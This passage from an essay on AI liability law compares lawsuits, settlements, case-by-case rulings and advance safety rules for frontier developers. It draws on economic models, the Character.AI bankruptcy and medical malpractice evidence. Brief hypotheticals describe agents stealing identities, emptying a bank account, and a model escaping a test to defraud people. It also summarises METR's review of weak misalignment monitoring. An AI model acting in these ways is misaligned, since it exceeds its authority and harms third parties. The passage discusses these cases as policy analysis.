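Models change faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, the same month the Raines sued over it. If a jury eventually decides what tests GPT-4o needed, most users will have stopped using the model long before. Legislation also lags behind the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

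The more specific a decision is, the sooner it goes out of date. A holding that GPT-4o needed a particular filter would soon be obsolete, while a holding that a developer must test its model in the kinds of long conversations users have would apply to the next model too. Similarly, a rule limiting how often a chatbot may encourage suicide in tests should outlast a list of forbidden phrases.

### Does case law settle down?

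Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer found in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010) that the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from suing in tort for purely financial harm, did not settle into a stable form in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. They were testing the claim, often made by defenders of the common law, that judges' mistakes cancel out as cases accumulate. Across the 461 state appeal court decisions they collected, the law developed differently in different states. The parties' relative economic power and the way plaintiffs framed their claims both influenced the results.

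This was one doctrine in one industry, and some of the variation may reflect real differences between states. But the record covers 35 years and 461 decisions, and AI technology will probably change radically before AI law has a record nearly that long.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages in their complaints. The eight states' courts may therefore rule differently on much the same accusations. That would be awkward for a company that runs one chatbot for the whole country, but it would also give legislators several rulings to compare.

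### When a regulator announces a rule in a case

An American regulator that faces a new danger can often choose between deciding individual cases and writing a general rule. The leading decision is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC had found no fraud, and no regulation forbade the purchases.

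The Supreme Court upheld the SEC by five votes to two. It said that the choice between general rules and individual decisions "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". A regulator may not have foreseen a problem, may not yet know enough to write a rule, or may face a problem too varied for any rule to fit, and all three situations describe frontier AI rather well.

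Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the SEC had penalised the managers for something no law had prohibited when they did it. The usual complaint about making rules through cases is similar: only the company that loses had no way to know the rule in advance, because its competitors can learn it from the case. The losing company may also be too small to afford to contest the case. Rytr, for example, settled with the FTC.

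The majority answered that a regulator must weigh the harm of surprising somebody against the harm of letting the conduct stand. That balance favours the regulator much more when it orders a correction than when it imposes a fine. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on indecency after the broadcasts. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a company that the SEC accuses of securities fraud can insist on a jury trial if the agency seeks a civil penalty, so some regulators can no longer impose such penalties in their own hearings.

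When nobody foresaw a harm, a sensible regulator would start with an order against one developer, without a fine, and write a rule once it had seen what several cases had in common.

### Cases that settle

All of this depends on someone deciding the case. *Garcia* settled before trial, as most civil claims do. A settlement pays the family, often sooner and more certainly than a trial would, but it gives other judges no decision to follow.

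A company that faces many similar claims has a particular reason to settle the ones it might lose. Marc Galanter described this in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Suppose that a developer faces 33 claims and has a 40 per cent chance of losing the first trial. Losing would cost it $5 million and add $1 million to the price of settling each of the other 32, while winning would leave those prices unchanged. (The figures are invented, and legal fees are left out.) The developer's expected cost of going to trial is

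0.40 × ($5 million + $32 million) = $14.8 million,

but the plaintiff can expect to win only

0.40 × $5 million = $2 million.

Any settlement between those two figures leaves both the plaintiff and the developer better off. The developer will tend to make good offers to the plaintiffs with the best cases, and the cases that reach judgment will tend to be those it expects to win. Judges will then make law from a sample of cases that the developer helped choose.

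A family can refuse a settlement because it wants a public verdict, but that is a lot to ask of a parent with medical bills or funeral costs. State attorneys general can hold out longer, but they settle too, as they did with Meta in August 2026.

Legislators could at least stop settlements from hiding what the parties learned. Florida law has barred courts since 1990 from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and it voids private agreements to conceal one. Such a law would not create precedent, but it would let a regulator writing a rule, or an expert for the next family that sues, learn from a case that never reached a jury.

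## Does the threat of liability make developers more careful than rules set beforehand?

Liability is meant to deter harm as well as compensate for it. A developer that expects to pay for the injuries its models cause has a reason to prevent them, even if every claim against it ends in a settlement. Safety rules aim to prevent injuries more directly, by requiring developers to take specific precautions before a release.

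### Shavell's comparison

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the standard economic comparison of liability and rules set beforehand. Which one controls a risk better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers usually do, since they have the models, the test results and many of the experts. Officials who know less tend to write one rule for everybody. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that such a rule makes safer companies take too many precautions and more dangerous ones too few. But regulators sometimes know more than the companies.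 If six developers each see their chatbot talk one patient out of taking his medication, each may dismiss it as a fluke, while an official with all six reports would not. Shavell's model also covers companies that underestimate a risk and so take too little care, which a rule can correct.

A company also has less reason to be careful if its victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they cannot tell which open model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing a model's weights makes misuse both more likely and harder to trace, so the fear of lawsuits can push a developer towards this riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly counteracts this, because a jury could find the decision to publish the weights careless.

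Liability normally costs less to run than rules set beforehand, because courts look only at companies that may have hurt someone, while inspectors have to check every company. That advantage shrinks with frontier AI, since there are few developers to inspect and lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about half of what American tort litigation pays out, compared with 85 per cent under the vaccine injury scheme.

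Shavell thought existing law was broadly sensible to rely mainly on liability for ordinary accidents and to regulate serious hazards to health or the environment more heavily. A frontier model doesn't fit neatly into either group, since the same model can give bad advice to a cleaner and help someone else attack a hospital network.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and that a $30 million precaution would halve that chance. (The figures are invented.) On average, the precaution saves the public

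0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million,

so the developer ought to take it. But if the whole company is worth $4 billion, that is the most it can lose. To its owners the precaution is worth only

0.005 × $4 billion = $20 million,

and they will decline to spend $30 million on it. A regulator that knew about the precaution could simply require it.

That calculation assumes strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives companies better incentives when they might become insolvent, and the same figures illustrate this. A company that skips the precaution has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $40 million. If taking the precaution would convince a jury that the company had been careful, the company could avoid all liability by spending $30 million, which would be worthwhile. But this advantage is easily lost. If there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody would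 trace the harm to the company, the expected loss falls to $28 million and the owners will again skip the precaution.

Ramakrishnan also worries about the months between a disaster and the court's judgment. A company that expects to be ruined has little to lose from another gamble, and might rush out a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Companies can also reduce their exposure to liability. When Congress toughened liability for oil spills in 1990, Royal Dutch/Shell announced that it would cut back American shipments in tankers it owned or managed. An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest services to small firms that rent its model.

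### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also mentioned "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

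Injured people often do badly in an American bankruptcy because the filing pauses their lawsuits and they generally collect only after secured lenders and the lawyers running the case. In early December, Character.ai announced two winning bids, one of over $32 million for its app and models and one of $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of its technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the bids roughly match the company's debts, so little may be left for people whose claims a court has not yet valued.

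Several families fared better because they had also sued Google. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle on undisclosed terms. It is still unknown what the remaining claimants will recover. A bankruptcy judge can let a buyer take over a business free of most old claims, so the app may continue under new owners while the people it injured wait to be paid alongside the company's other creditors.

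The lawsuits imposed a cost on Character.AI, and other start-ups will have noticed. But they concerned injuries to individuals, which fall far short of a catastrophe. A small developer cannot pay more than it has, so liability can become a weaker deterrent well before the harm reaches billions of dollars.

### Looking for dangers nobody has noticed

The threat of liability can make a developer look harder for dangers, though it cannot make the developer guard against a specific danger it cannot imagine. A company that must pay for flaws it failed to find saves money by finding them first, and nobody has to tell it where to look. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) counts this as a major advantage over detailed rules, because a company that has met every item on a regulator's list has little reason to do more.

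Ramakrishnan thinks the fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that its model can cause the harm and that the company knew it could, and that knowledge may expose it to punitive damages. Drug makers have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators require them to test anyway.

Suppose that a broad search for unknown flaws costs $5 million and has a 3 per cent chance of finding one that would have cost the company $400 million in damages. It saves $12 million on average and looks worthwhile. But suppose the search also has a 20 per cent chance of producing a vague warning that nobody can resolve, and that such a warning, read out in court years later, adds $50 million to the company's expected damages. The net gain is

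$12 million − $5 million − (0.20 × $50 million) = −$3 million,

and a company that cared only about money would not search. (All these figures are invented as well.)

Whether Weil or Ramakrishnan is right about a given search therefore depends on how often it finds something the developer can fix. Testing frontier models seems to produce plenty of vague warnings, like the testers' feeling in April 2025 that GPT-4o was slightly off. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because jurors would still award more against a company that knew of a risk, and having evidence that a model caused an injury would cost the company even more.

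### Making ignorance expensive

A legislature could require testing, so that a developer could not avoid learning of dangers by choosing not to test. It cannot list tests for dangers nobody has thought of, but it can require open-ended work, such as giving outside testers a month with the model or having staff study a sample of real conversations every week. A reluctant company might do this work badly, and officials would find that harder to prove than a skipped test.

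Protecting disclosures from use in lawsuits would help with the vague warnings. Since 2005, federal law has kept hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, while leaving patients free to use their own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident but not the chat logs or the original test results. As with companies' own risk analyses, though, it seems better to let jurors see the evidence and bar punitive damages, here for developers that report promptly.

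Ramakrishnan instead suggests making it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of incidents. A developer that lost a case would pay extra if it had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not employed such investigators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan still doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and to give outsiders the power to check.

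In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An injury suit could hardly have produced these findings, because there was no injury to sue over.

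Outside review of this kind answers much of Ramakrishnan's objection, if developers cannot refuse it. Evaluators currently depend on developers' cooperation for access, and Ramakrishnan notes that several METR employees used to work for frontier companies. METR was still blunt about Anthropic. A legal right of access would make it less risky for future evaluators to be blunt.

### Punitive damages for near misses

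Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators need some agreement before they can pass a costly rule. Under liability, a company that believes its model is harmless can release it and pay if it turns out to be wrong. The argument is persuasive for injuries the company can pay for, but a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to pay damages or bring a lawsuit.

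Weil's answer, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to collect for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of risk. Suppose that a careless way of training agents creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. It also creates a 10 per cent chance of a lesser accident, in which an agent empties a firm's bank account of $5 million. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages to the lesser case, the developer would expect to pay

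0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million,

and would take the disaster into account when it chose its training method.

The arithmetic is correct, but a court would have trouble using it. Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened, and if the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 200 times. A fine paid to the government might avoid that limit. The scheme also works only if the lesser accident comes first, and some catastrophes may happen without one.

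Weil helped design a less ambitious reform, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In one of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities. The victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

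### Certification in return for protection

Ball takes nearly the opposite position on harms that users cause, and would limit developers' liability for them. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy. Ball also argues that without that limit, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards for frontier developers, in whatever order accidents occurred.

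Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

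Developers might all choose the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would immediately end liability protection for every developer it had certified. That gives each developer a reason to avoid a lax auditor, but it also punishes several companies for one company's failure, and a commission might hesitate to do so if the auditor had certified half the industry.

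The word "misuse" would also cause problems. Vandana Joshi's claim over the Florida State University shooting concerns a crime by a user, so a certificate might well defeat it. But she also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. A certificate based on last year's tests would be a poor reason to reject a claim about something those tests never covered. Ball's milder version is better for unforeseen harms. Under it, a certificate only creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut.

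### Insurers as regulators

Insurers might do some of a regulator's work, because a company that insures a developer risks its own money and can demand precautions in return for cover. Evidence from other fields is mixed. American anaesthetists began studying insurers' closed malpractice files in the mid-1980s and found many injuries that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell liability insurance for company directors for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

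Frontier AI looks more like the second case for now. The anaesthetists had thousands of similar accidents to study, while insurers have few settled claims about chatbots and none about a catastrophe. They may prefer not to sell cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to find any. A law requiring developers to insure would make more money available to pay claims, but the law would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the policy.

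### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from other industries, mostly medicine. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Fearing similar lawsuits, many suppliers of materials for all kinds of implants stopped selling to implant makers.

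Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants probably does not explain the drop. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the cost of any injuries the devices might have caused.

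Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many small firms, some of which will go bankrupt and leave it as the only defendant worth suing. It might respond by refusing to supply firms that build therapy chatbots, which would prevent some harm but also deny some people help. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

Liability does not always have this effect. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Michael Moore, which Galasso and Luo describe, found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found less medical-device patenting in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less use for inventions that prevent injuries. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that lawsuits over a type of device led both the defendants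 and their competitors to introduce fewer new products of that type, but patenting did not fall. We cannot tell whether deterrence worked or failed in that case without knowing whether the missing products were dangerous.

Studies of malpractice reform come closer to measuring safety. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) compared elderly heart patients in states that had and had not limited doctors' liability. Limits that directly reduced awards cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent and had no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so the extra liability had apparently done little to make patients safer. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) found that avoidable injuries in hospital gradually rose in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005, relative to comparable states.

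*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, may explain part of the disagreement. They found that capping damages had little effect on the quality of care, but that care improved somewhat where the law began to require a higher standard than local doctors had been providing. The required standard seems to have mattered more than the size of the damages for falling short of it.

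These findings about doctors don't apply neatly to AI. Doctors are insured, often at premiums that hardly depend on their own record, and they treat known illnesses one patient at a time. A frontier developer may pay its own damages and can injure thousands of people with one update, so liability could influence it more. But the standard of care is much less clear for an AI release than for treating a heart attack, and judging by Frakes and Jena's evidence, that could weaken liability's effect.

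### Why a modest rule can make liability work better

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) starts from uncertainty about the legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays nothing for the harm it causes if it took enough care, but pays for all of it if it fell slightly short. A company that knows roughly how much care the court will require will take a little more to be safe. If it has almost no idea, extra care barely changes its chance of losing in court and it may escape liability with less, so it tends to take too little. A 1987 working version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example.

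A minimum safety rule can correct this, even one that asks for less than the ideal amount of care. Suppose that a developer is choosing between basic and thorough testing, and that before any rule exists it sees a 25 per cent chance that a court would accept even less than basic testing. A regulator then makes basic testing compulsory. That possibility disappears, and each of the others becomes a third more likely. (The figures are invented.)

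| | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $10 million | $40 million |
| Expected injuries | $100 million | $60 million |
| Chance of liability without the rule | 55% | 45% |
| Company's expected cost without the rule | $65 million | $67 million |
| Chance of liability with the rule | 73% | 60% |
| Company's expected cost with the rule | $83 million | $76 million |

Thorough testing is better for the public because the total cost of testing and injuries is $100 million instead of $110 million. The rule leads the company to choose thorough testing over basic testing, although the regulator required only the basic kind. In a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the general result needs one further mild assumption.

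The rule would do harm if developers were already too cautious, because it would make them even more so. It also works only if courts treat it as a minimum. If obeying it were a complete defence, the company in the table would do only basic testing. Ball's full protection for certified developers has this weakness for harms from misuse, unless the auditors demand the right amount of care on their own.

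Shavell reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each company is can set a moderate rule for all of them and rely on liability to make the more dangerous ones take further precautions. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining regulation and liability may also be best when damages cannot fully compensate the victim, as when someone dies.

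In Shavell's model, liability adds nothing to a rule when companies have too little to lose or are too unlikely to be sued. Every company then does exactly what the rule requires. For the largest harms from frontier AI, the regulator would therefore have to set the rule at the full level of care it wanted.
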